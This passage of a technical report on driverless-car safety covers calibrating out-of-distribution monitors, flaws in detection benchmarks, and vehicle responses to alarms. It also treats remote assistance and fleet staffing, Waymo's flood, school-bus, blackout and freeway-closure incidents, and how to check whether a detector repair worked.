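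The smallest possible p is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 5% rate needs at least 19 examples. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the researchers recorded 19 successful runs for each task, took the highest score in each run, and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 values.

A rate of 1 in 36,000 decisions would need at least 35,999 examples. An hour of video at ten frames per second contains 36,000 frames, but they would not count as 36,000 separate examples. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that data recorded over time on a robot tend to be correlated and therefore not exchangeable. Using only the highest score from each run, as in the surgical study, avoids this problem within each run. A developer could treat each hour of ordinary driving as one example and require that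 at most 10% of hours contain a false alarm. With 99 recorded hours, the threshold would be the tenth-highest of the hourly maximums. The recorded hours would still have to resemble those the car will drive, so a threshold calibrated in a dry summer would not guarantee the 10% limit in November.

The bound also applies only to the average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains, so the false alarm rate for a particular set can exceed it. With 19 calibration runs and a nominal rate of 5%, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 13.5%.

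None of this ensures that the monitor catches unfamiliar input. According to the same work, no calibration can do so without examples of failure or assumptions about the unfamiliar situations. The method in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates on examples that the monitor should flag and bounds the share it misses, again only for new cases exchangeable with those examples. Calibrating on workers in yellow vests could therefore bound the misses for similar workers in yellow vests, but not for workers in pink ones or for tape.

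### A calibration on street images

A threshold can meet its target on average and still fail badly for some kinds of object. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, measured this on the BDD100K driving images. Their monitor uses the features inside each box that a detector reports to compute a Mahalanobis distance. They set it to flag 5% of familiar boxes, then checked eight groups of boxes, divided by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image.

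With one threshold for all boxes, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% in one group to 36.6% in another. Calibrating each group separately and correcting for the remaining effect of size narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%. The share of unknown objects that passed as familiar fell from 38.8% to 19.1%, averaged over two test sets. Grouping boxes by size alone still left one group with a false alarm rate of 36.2%. Boxes that touch the edge of the image matter on the road because a worker who steps into view first appears there.

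The calibration covers only boxes that the detector reported. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that conformal methods for detectors differ mainly in the quantity they calibrate, which determines whether they cover objects the detector never finds. One method it describes calibrates the detector's confidence cut-off, so undetected objects count towards the guarantee, but the method does not limit false detections. A developer who reads that a monitor has a "guaranteed 5% rate" should find out what the 5% is a percentage of.

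### Outliers that are too easy

A calibrated monitor still needs to be tested on unfamiliar input, and the result can depend on which input is chosen. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) compares standard OOD scores on changed versions of ImageNet. For images close to the training data, most scores had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59, little better than chance. For a larger change, the best distance-based scores reached 0.85 to 0.87. A familiar worker in a new vest colour is probably closer to the smaller changes.

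Unknown objects in a test usually come from a different data set than the familiar ones, so a monitor can score well by recognising the data set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) makes this criticism even of test sets whose creators inspected every image. Lee, Park and Kang checked for the problem by scoring background boxes that contained no object. A monitor that judges objects should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these boxes, because it should not be able to tell which data set they came from. Their monitor stayed within 0.06 of that on the driving data but reached 0.735 on one pairing of everyday photographs. Part of its AUROC of 0.945 for detecting unknown objects on that pairing may therefore have had nothing to do with the objects.

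The test can also leave out very unusual objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark used in most work on unknown objects in object detection. A detector trained on BDD100K reported no boxes in 59% of the images in one "unknown" set. AUROC and FPR95 use only reported boxes, so the published figures for that set cover only about 40% of its images.

When Montoya and colleagues counted the labelled objects instead, they found that the methods had missed most of them. The methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled a known class, such as a zebra for a detector trained to detect horses. For objects least like the training data, scores based on the detector's output identified about 3%, and scores based on its features identified about 9%. AUROC differed little between these sets. In image classification, unknown classes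 that resemble known ones are usually harder to detect, but an object detector may not draw a box around something very strange.

### Thresholds tuned on the answers

Many papers choose a threshold or other settings using part of the same unfamiliar data on which they report results. Dang and colleagues measured how much this helps. They tested 24 combinations of image data set, network and score against each of nine threats, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. For each of the 216 cases, they tuned the threshold in four ways: on familiar images alone, or on familiar images plus examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

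Thresholds tuned with examples of the tested threat performed best. Adding examples of the other eight threats instead didn't work as well, and the researchers recommend tuning with familiar data alone when the threat is unknown. They conclude that developers can't expect comparable results against a threat missing from the tuning data, which casts doubt on earlier evaluations.

The formula for choosing the threshold can also pick a bad one. The researchers first used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every image. The geometric mean of the true alarm rate and the share of correct answers accepted worked better, but it doesn't account for how rare failures are. For the invented monitor in the first table, it would select the 5% setting, which produces 180 false alarms an hour.

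### Known objects in the "unknown" set

Mistakes in the test data can make a monitor look worse than it is. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, examined 1,852 images from the same benchmark that were supposed to contain no known classes. They found 220 known objects in 104 of them, and these made up about 13% to 14% of everything the detectors reported in the set. If a monitor correctly accepted a car in one of these images, it was scored as having missed an unknown object. These mistakes raised FPR95 by 5.6 percentage points for the driving detector and 9.9 for one trained on everyday photographs. *In or Out?* reports that more than half of the data in some older test sets for ImageNet contained known classes.

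Unlabelled unknown objects in the test images also affect the threshold. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images contain at least one. If the detector mistakes such an object for a car and the monitor flags it, the correct warning counts as a false alarm. Keeping the recorded rate at 5% then requires a threshold that flags fewer detections, which lets more unknown objects through.

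Wu and colleagues also found that birds with rare shapes or colours often had very high OOD scores, sometimes higher than those of most real unknown objects. They recommend reporting results with and without such atypical examples of known classes. Excluding them improved the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score from 53.8% to 44.7%. The results without them are the wrong ones for a developer worried about yellow vests to rely on, because a worker in yellow is an atypical example of a known class, and the exclusion could remove the cases the developer needs to test.

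### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

The base-rate calculation assumed that unfamiliar input and errors coincide. Guérin and colleagues studied what happens when they don't by simulating a perfect OOD monitor, which used the true labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They tested it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the monitor missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the images had changed in appearance.

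The ranking of six real monitors also changed when the researchers scored them on how well they caught the classifier's errors instead of how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. The monitor that wins an OOD benchmark may therefore not be the one that catches the most errors. The paper also proposes fitting the monitor only on training images that the classifier gets right. For one type of monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

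### A test for vests and tape

A useful test for the two hazards in this report must measure errors, use unfamiliar examples that were kept out of tuning, and account for the distance to the hazard.

To test the monitor on workers, the developer needs vest colours that appear nowhere in the data used to train the detector, fit the monitor or set the threshold. If yellow is already in the training data, the developer could use pink or white instead, or remove yellow and retrain the detector and monitor. Several colours are better than one, because a monitor might flag a single colour by luck. For tape, the developer should hold out whole layouts, such as tape strung between cones, tied to a police car, sagging or twisted edge-on. Holding out random frames is not enough, because neighbouring frames of the same strip would appear on both sides of the split.

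Each encounter needs a matching control from the same street, camera and time of day, with the worker in a familiar colour or the tape removed. Otherwise the monitor could succeed by recognising the test site. Other controls should include kerbside tape that leaves the road open and people in unusual clothes whom the detector still finds.

The test then has four steps:

1. Set the threshold and the number of consecutive alarms on ordinary drives, to meet a limit such as one false alarm in ten hours, and change neither afterwards. Zimmermann and colleagues followed this rule when they fixed a threshold on ordinary photographs and applied it unchanged to six kinds of altered image.
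2. Replay each encounter and record the distance at which the detector first gives a usable detection and the distance at which the monitor completes its alarm.
3. Count a miss if the detector has reported nothing usable by the last point at which the car could stop, 21 m away at 25 mph. For tape, a correctly closed lane also counts as a usable detection.
4. Count a miss as caught in time if the monitor has completed its alarm by that point.

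The main result is the number of misses caught in time divided by all misses. Here are invented results at 25 mph:

| | Held-out vest colours | Held-out tape layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 200 | 100 |
| Misses by the detector | 50 | 80 |
| Misses with an alarm at any distance | 30 (60%) | 40 (50%) |
| Misses with an alarm in time to stop | 18 (36%) | 8 (10%) |
| Matched controls with an alarm | 1 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

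If the test ignored distance, this monitor would appear to catch half of the missed tape, although the car could have stopped for only a tenth of it. The monitor is more useful for vests, but with only 50 misses, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 51%. If a third of the matched controls had also triggered alarms, most of its apparent success with vests would have been due to alarms triggered by the street scene.

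*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor can achieve a short average detection time by raising very few alarms, or by raising one immediately on every run. The developer should therefore report the share of cases caught in time alongside the number of false alarms per hour, and repeat the count at the highest speed in the operational design domain. At 35 mph, the car needs 38 m to stop, so an alarm raised 25 m before the tape no longer counts as in time.

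## Deciding what the vehicle does when the alarm sounds

An alarm that sounds in time to stop is useful only if the vehicle's response makes the situation safer. The planner has to choose that response without knowing what triggered the alarm. It also has to allow for false alarms, which usually outnumber real ones, so any frequent response has to be mild.

### Six responses and the hazards they create

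The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how much they interrupt a trip.

| Response | When it is safe | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Traffic behind can react, and the danger falls with speed | A rear-end collision, or driving slowly into something dangerous at any speed |
| Widen the margins | The hazard is beside the vehicle's path, with clear space on the other side | Moving into a cycle lane or oncoming traffic |
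| Treat the unknown as an obstacle | The object is solid, with room to pass or stop | Driving round the end of a closure, or braking hard for a plastic bag |
| Ask a person | The vehicle is stationary, or can stop safely while it waits | A wrong answer, or a queue of waiting vehicles |
| Stop in lane | The road ahead may be impassable, and following traffic is slow | Blocking a fire engine, a bus or other driverless cars |
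| Pull over | The vehicle has a clear space and a clear path to it | Crossing a cycle lane while perception is in doubt, or parking where emergency crews need to work |

Slowing down at an alarm greatly shortens the car's stopping distance and causes little interruption. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, the car needs 21 m to stop from 25 mph but only 9 m from 15 mph. The lower speed also gives it more time to get a better view of a worker or a strip of tape.

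Treating the unknown as an obstacle suits a worker in yellow, provided the planner accounts for the worker moving. It can produce the wrong manoeuvre for tape, because planners look for ways round obstacles. If tape runs from a pole to a police car, the gap on the far side of the car may be wide enough to drive through, but it leads into the closed area. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a Waymo car that briefly drove onto a freeway shoulder while trying to overtake a rolling police roadblock. Trying to go round the police cars was wrong, however the software had classified them.

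A minimal risk condition is the engineering term for a stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. Stopping in lane can be right for a moment. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car that hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote assistant later directed it to the kerb. At a fire scene, the same stop can delay emergency workers. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reports that unexpected stops lasted from minutes to hours. The city's slides also note that eye contact and simple gestures, which work with a human driver, are much faster than contacting a company's remote staff.

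### The car that detected a flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the notice Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow for such water but not stop.

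A better monitor would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the hazard. Slowing down helps protect a worker because a slower car stops sooner and hits less hard. It helps much less with deep or fast-moving water or a live wire.

The notice gives no cause. The planner may have weighed a small chance of deep water against the risk of stopping on a fast road. If driving into deep water is 500 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 0.2%. A planner that stopped only when deep water was more likely than not would use a threshold 250 times too high.

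On the day of the incident, Waymo applied weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when flood risk was high. This made encounters with floodwater less likely but did not change how a car would respond to one. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) listed the final remedy as still in development. That month, several Waymo cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta, one of them had to be recovered, and the company paused service there, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It is not clear whether the restrictions covered those streets.

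### Koopman's four conditions for asking a person

A car that can't resolve an alarm can ask a remote assistant. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such people, and that their help makes the service safe only if four things go right:

1. The vehicle recognises when to ask. Koopman considers this far from solved, because learned models tend to be overconfident about edge cases.
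2. The assistant understands the scene. This may mean reviewing earlier events, such as whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant has the time and authority to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or more, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. The assistant answers correctly. The car often can't detect a mistake, so companies need training, qualification and monitoring to keep mistakes rare.

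If neither the detector nor the monitor reacts to a worker in yellow, the first condition fails and nobody learns about the worker until afterwards. The third condition fails for any hazard the car is about to reach. In February 2026 Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which was investigating remote assistance, that answering a car's request takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that requests are not designed for real-time collision avoidance. A car at 25 mph travels 56 m in five seconds, so it has to slow down or stop before it asks for help.

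### A wrong answer in Austin

The Austin case comes from NTSB's preliminary record, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus.

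The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human-driven car passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier.

The first condition held because the car stopped and sent the assistant a question. The assistant had the authority to answer, and the car could have waited longer because it was stationary. The fourth condition failed, and the second may have failed too. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or been influenced by the four drivers who had just passed it.

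All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites Austin as a reason for doubt. The claim is plausible for some advice, since a car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But if the car queries an operator because it is uncertain whether the signals are active, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

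It could still treat the answer as evidence instead of a verdict. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 70%, and assistants answer wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives:

odds of active signals = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.12

That is still an 11% chance, which is too high to drive past children. A second "No" from an assistant working independently would lower it to about 0.6%. The reduction would be smaller if both assistants were watching the same unclear video.

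The wording of a question also matters for tape. An assistant who sees fallen tape and is asked whether the object ahead is safe to drive over could truthfully answer yes while the street is still closed. Asking "Is this street closed?" would get the information required for planning, but the assistant may have to watch earlier video to answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation and waited for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended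 its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, give roughly this figure as the number of stalled cars, but it counts stops, and there were about two per car. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

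The driving software handled most intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars also asked for help when they needed it, if anything too often, and there are no reports that assistants gave wrong answers. Koopman's third condition failed because assistants could not answer the requests in time. He told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

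*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked traffic at the burning substation that had caused the blackout, and firefighters had to move the car. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already on the street.

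Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that a Waymo attorney told a safety forum that in such conditions a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" even without a reply. Proceeding is reasonable at a dark signal, where the car can safely follow the four-way stop rule. There is no equivalent rule for emergency tape, so a car that proceeded without a reply could drive into the taped-off scene.

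### How many assistants a fleet needs

The number of assistants busy at a typical moment is:

assistants = cars on the road × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, 3,000 vehicles and more than four million miles driven a week. That is about 24,000 miles an hour, so if the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment. None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their cars request help, so the request rates and durations below are invented. In the blackout, each car requests help after every 10 minutes of driving and each request takes 2 minutes, so each car makes five requests an hour.

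| | Cars on the road | Requests per car per hour | Minutes per request | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Blackout, cars in the dark area | 800 | 5 | 2 | 133 |
| Blackout, cars elsewhere | 800 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

On an ordinary day, an average of 27 requests are in progress. If requests arrive at random, that number varies by about √27, or 5, so 37 assistants would be enough nearly all the time, and 70 looks generous.

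The blackout requires about 147 assistants. With 13 of the 70 assistants busy elsewhere, 57 remain for the dark area, and they can handle 28.5 requests a minute. A waiting car does not send another request, so the queue stops growing once each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 28 minutes. In each 28-minute cycle, a car drives for 10 minutes, waits for 16 and spends 2 with an assistant. At any moment, about 460 cars are stopped in the street, waiting for an assistant.

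Another 76 assistants would clear the queue if they were trained and available within minutes. Cutting the average request to 46 seconds or reducing the number of cars in the area to about 340 would also clear it. The last option supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner, although the cars need somewhere to go. These figures are based on averages and leave no slack, so a company would need to do somewhat better than any of them.

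The monitor's threshold also affects staffing. If 1,600 cars each sent an assistant one false alarm every ten hours, and each alarm took a minute to handle, the alarms would occupy about 3 people. At 180 false alarms an hour per car, the rate in the previous section's first example, they would occupy 4,800.

Fleet operators also have to plan for events worse than the last one. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. At the hearing that KQED covered, Waymo's director of product management said the company can add assistants as demand rises. Its representatives did not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges.

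### No-entry zones that need no tape

Driverless cars can receive notice of some closures without relying on their sensors. California law lets emergency officials, including dispatchers and police officers, send an operator an "emergency geofencing message". The message identifies a place by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means, and directs driverless cars to leave or avoid it, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*. The operator must pass the direction on to its cars within two minutes, according to the law as published on FindLaw.

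On 28 April 2026, California approved rules that put this into practice, which the California DMV describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cars inside the zone must leave, and no others may enter. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the official sets how long the zone lasts and can extend it.

An operator can mark the zone on its cars' maps, and the planner can then reject every route through it. This works even if the detector has no label for tape, the lidar beams miss it, or nobody has put any up yet. It would also help in a case like the one in Phoenix, because the zone stays in force when the tape falls down. Waymo's blackout regions and flood restrictions work the same way, but the company draws them itself.

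### The first minutes of an emergency

A zone does not exist until somebody sends a message to the robotaxi companies. The first officer at a crash may be treating the injured, and may string tape well before anyone sends it. The operator then has two minutes after receiving the message to pass instructions to its cars. A car at 25 mph covers 1.3 km in that time, so any car within that distance could reach the scene before it receives instructions. A car already inside the zone needs further time, and a clear route, to leave after it receives them.

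A fire during the San Francisco blackout shows how this can go wrong. SFMTA's filing gives the sequence:

- **5:32 pm:** Dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent the robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area.
- **5:36 pm:** The first fire crew arrived. The city repeated the message a minute later.
- **5:43 pm:** A dispatcher called Waymo because one of its cars was fully blocking Grant Avenue and had stopped another crew from getting through.
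- **5:53 pm:** The dispatcher was still on hold, 21 minutes after the first message.

This was an unusually hard test because the blackout had overloaded Waymo's staff and the new rules were not yet in force. Those rules now require operators to answer first responders within 30 seconds, but moving the car can take longer. A San Francisco fire chief told the hearing that remote staff are sometimes unable to move a car. According to Axios, Zoox, another robotaxi company, needed about ten minutes to free cars stuck at a police scene in Las Vegas, even with remote help. California also requires an override that lets firefighters move a car themselves, but using it takes a firefighter away from the fire.

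Zones and remote assistance both depend on a working connection, and the San Francisco blackout also disrupted mobile networks. Motional and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro told Markey's office that their vehicles come to a safe stop if they lose contact. A vehicle that stops safely may still block a street inside a zone it was never notified about. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that when several cars stop together, some may have to move before others can, which is difficult if the operator treats each car separately.

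Until a zone arrives, the car has to rely on other signs that a street is closed, such as a police car parked across the lane, flashing lights or an officer's raised hand. A sensible default is to slow down at the first sign, stop far enough back to leave room for a fire engine, and then ask for guidance. Developers need to test the car on these cues as carefully as they test it on tape. One of the two recalls that Rivers describes covered 4,488 Waymo cars that might not stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals.

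## Repairing a gap and judging whether the repair worked

Keeping cars away from a hazard gives the developer time, but they eventually have to change the software that failed. For a learned detector, this usually means training it on new data. A repair can work on the recorded incident without making another one less likely, so the developer needs a test that shows whether it has also reduced the risk of future incidents.

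### From a recorded miss to a new release

The steps below apply only when the diagnosis has traced the miss to the detector, not to the sensors or the planner.

1. Run the recorded sensor data through the faulty software version until the miss repeats, and keep the recording as a permanent test.
2. Search the fleet's logs for similar encounters, including those that the detector handled well.
3. Set some of these encounters aside for testing before anyone trains on the rest. Split them by site and by worker, so that no worker appears on both sides.
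4. Collect, edit or generate further examples for training, and label the same kind of object in the older images.
5. Retrain the detector and refit the monitor.
6. Compare the old and new versions on the encounters set aside and on a broad sample of ordinary driving.

In the invented case from the diagnosis section, the detector gave a worker in yellow a 0.17 probability of being a person. That case also gives a rough idea of how many examples the fourth step needs. If 1 in 2,000 people in the data set wears yellow, a set of 100,000 people contains 50 in yellow. Adding about 200 more would raise the worker's probability to one half, but wearing yellow would still lower the probability of "person" until about 5,200 had been added.

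The developer could instead give the 50 existing examples 105 times their normal weight in training. In the formula, this has the same effect as adding 5,200 people. But a real network may memorise those 50 and still miss other workers in yellow.

To save time, a developer may train the existing network further on the new images alone. This can make the network worse at detecting cyclists or children, because nothing in the extra training rewards it for preserving what it had learned about them. Mixing the new images with the old ones reduces this risk but takes more computation.

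Retraining a detector changes the features it computes, so the monitor has to be rechecked. If the monitor measures distance from the old class averages, its earlier test results no longer apply. The developer has to recompute the averages, set a new threshold and measure the false alarms again.

### Checking for new errors

Two versions of a detector can have the same miss rate and miss different people. The developer should therefore run both on the same encounters and count how many errors the new version fixed and how many it introduced. Here are invented results for a repair that added workers in yellow vests:

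| Held-out group | Encounters | Errors before | Errors after | Fixed | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in yellow vests | 100 | 40 | 10 | 32 | 2 |
| Workers in pink vests | 100 | 38 | 35 | 6 | 3 |
| Pedestrians in dark clothes | 2,400 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Yellow signs, where the error is reporting a person | 500 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 13 |

The repair clearly worked for yellow vests, but six fixes against three new errors is weak evidence that it helped with pink ones. If the new version were no better, each changed result would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and a split at least this favourable would occur about a quarter of the time.

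For pedestrians in dark clothes, the number of misses stayed at 24, but the new version misses nine people whom the old one detected. Someone should look at all nine, because they may have something in common. With 18 changed results among 2,400, the comparison can rule out only increases in the miss rate above about 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Whether that is precise enough depends on how many pedestrians the fleet meets.

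The repair causes the errors on yellow signs. Suppose a distant sign's shape favours "sign" over "person" by only 3 to 1. Before the repair, yellow was 100 times as common on other objects as on people, which raised the odds to 300 to 1, a 0.997 probability that the object is a sign. Once yellow is equally common on both, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.75. The system will then mistake some signs for people, and the car may brake for them. The developer could add more distant yellow signs to the training data, or accept some extra braking so that the car detects the workers.

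### Why adding yellow vests may fix only yellow vests

The formula has a separate ratio for each colour, so new images of people in yellow change the ratio for yellow but not the ratio for pink. If hardly anyone in the training data wears pink and many signs or vehicles are pink, workers in pink face the same penalty as before.

A real network may do better than that. In the earlier example with two features, the network could ignore shape because colour alone separated people from signs. Once the training images include people in yellow, that network needs shape to tell them from yellow signs, and shape would also help it recognise a worker in pink. But a real network could instead learn a narrower rule, such as that yellow with two grey stripes means "person". That rule would fit the new training images perfectly but fail on a worker in a plain yellow raincoat.

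Only a test on clothing colours absent from the new data can show which of these happened. If the detector fails the test, the developer can recolour clothing at random throughout the training set, so that no colour is evidence against "person". But the detector can then no longer use fluorescent colours to help find workers. For tape, the equivalent test uses layouts absent from the new data.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

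Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones are an unusually well-documented test of repair. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, the cars did not recognise the signs. The roadworks were planned, so advance information about them could have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

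On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger's post from the next day about a car that went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet.

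In the notice, Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault, which can occur even if the perception system identifies every cone correctly, and the second is a perception fault. The words "and/or" leave open whether the cars had one fault or both, and whether all seven had the same one. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank in both the version it sent to NHTSA on 17 June and the amended version of 2 July.

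### The June update

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. According to the amended notice, the new version:

- recognises freeway construction zones better
- gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards
- slows the car when it detects that it may be in one
- responds better to emergency vehicles in such places.

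Waymo also changed its operations, both to identify pre-planned zones and to let remote assistants do more for a car that enters one.

It is also sensible for the car to slow down when it detects a possible hazard, because slowing down doesn't require a confident detection. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car needs 120 m to stop from 65 mph and 61 m from 45 mph.

According to the notice, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but passengers seem to have waited another month. Barmann and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, both reported the return in late July. It started in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles due to follow within days. The June date may refer to driving without public passengers, though Waymo did not say so in the notice.

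### Highway 101 and the California restriction

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

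California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

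The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo also paused driverless freeway service in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had the service as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that there was no collision on Highway 101 and nobody was hurt. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car.

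*Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported the pause on 20 November. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. According to Potter, the DMV has set no timeline.

### What the new entries show about the repair

Waymo's cars entered another closure even though the company had full access to its own logs and had tried twice to repair the problem. This is good evidence that a hazard can remain after a completed recall, but much weaker evidence that the June update had no effect.

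The 16 entries described in the notice and the November reports fall on only four days. Cars that enter the same closure on the same day are not independent, so days are a better unit for a rough calculation. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and three of the four days came in the following six months. At that rate, we would expect an average of 1.6 such days in the 14 weeks between the late-July return and 5 November, and one or none about half the time. The single day that occurred is therefore consistent with the update having no effect. It is also consistent with the update having halved the rate, since there would still be about a 55% chance of at least one such day.

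This calculation assumes that the amount of freeway driving stayed constant, which is unlikely, and that the public record includes every time a car entered a closure. Waymo could make a far better calculation possible by publishing how many active closures its cars encountered, and how many they entered, before and after the update.

The cause of the entries is even less clear. In Phoenix the cars drove past signs, and in May they drove between cones. It is unclear from the Burlingame reports how the cars got in. These events could share one underlying fault or have separate ones. No published evidence shows that Waymo's training data lacked construction zones, so calling these entries out-of-distribution failures would be a guess. The update changed recognition, priorities and speed at the same time as the operational measures took effect, so even an autumn without another entry would not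 have shown which change mattered.

The Interstate 280 event may show how narrow a repair can be. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The reports of the event mention no construction zone, only a police traffic break on an open freeway.

### School buses in Austin

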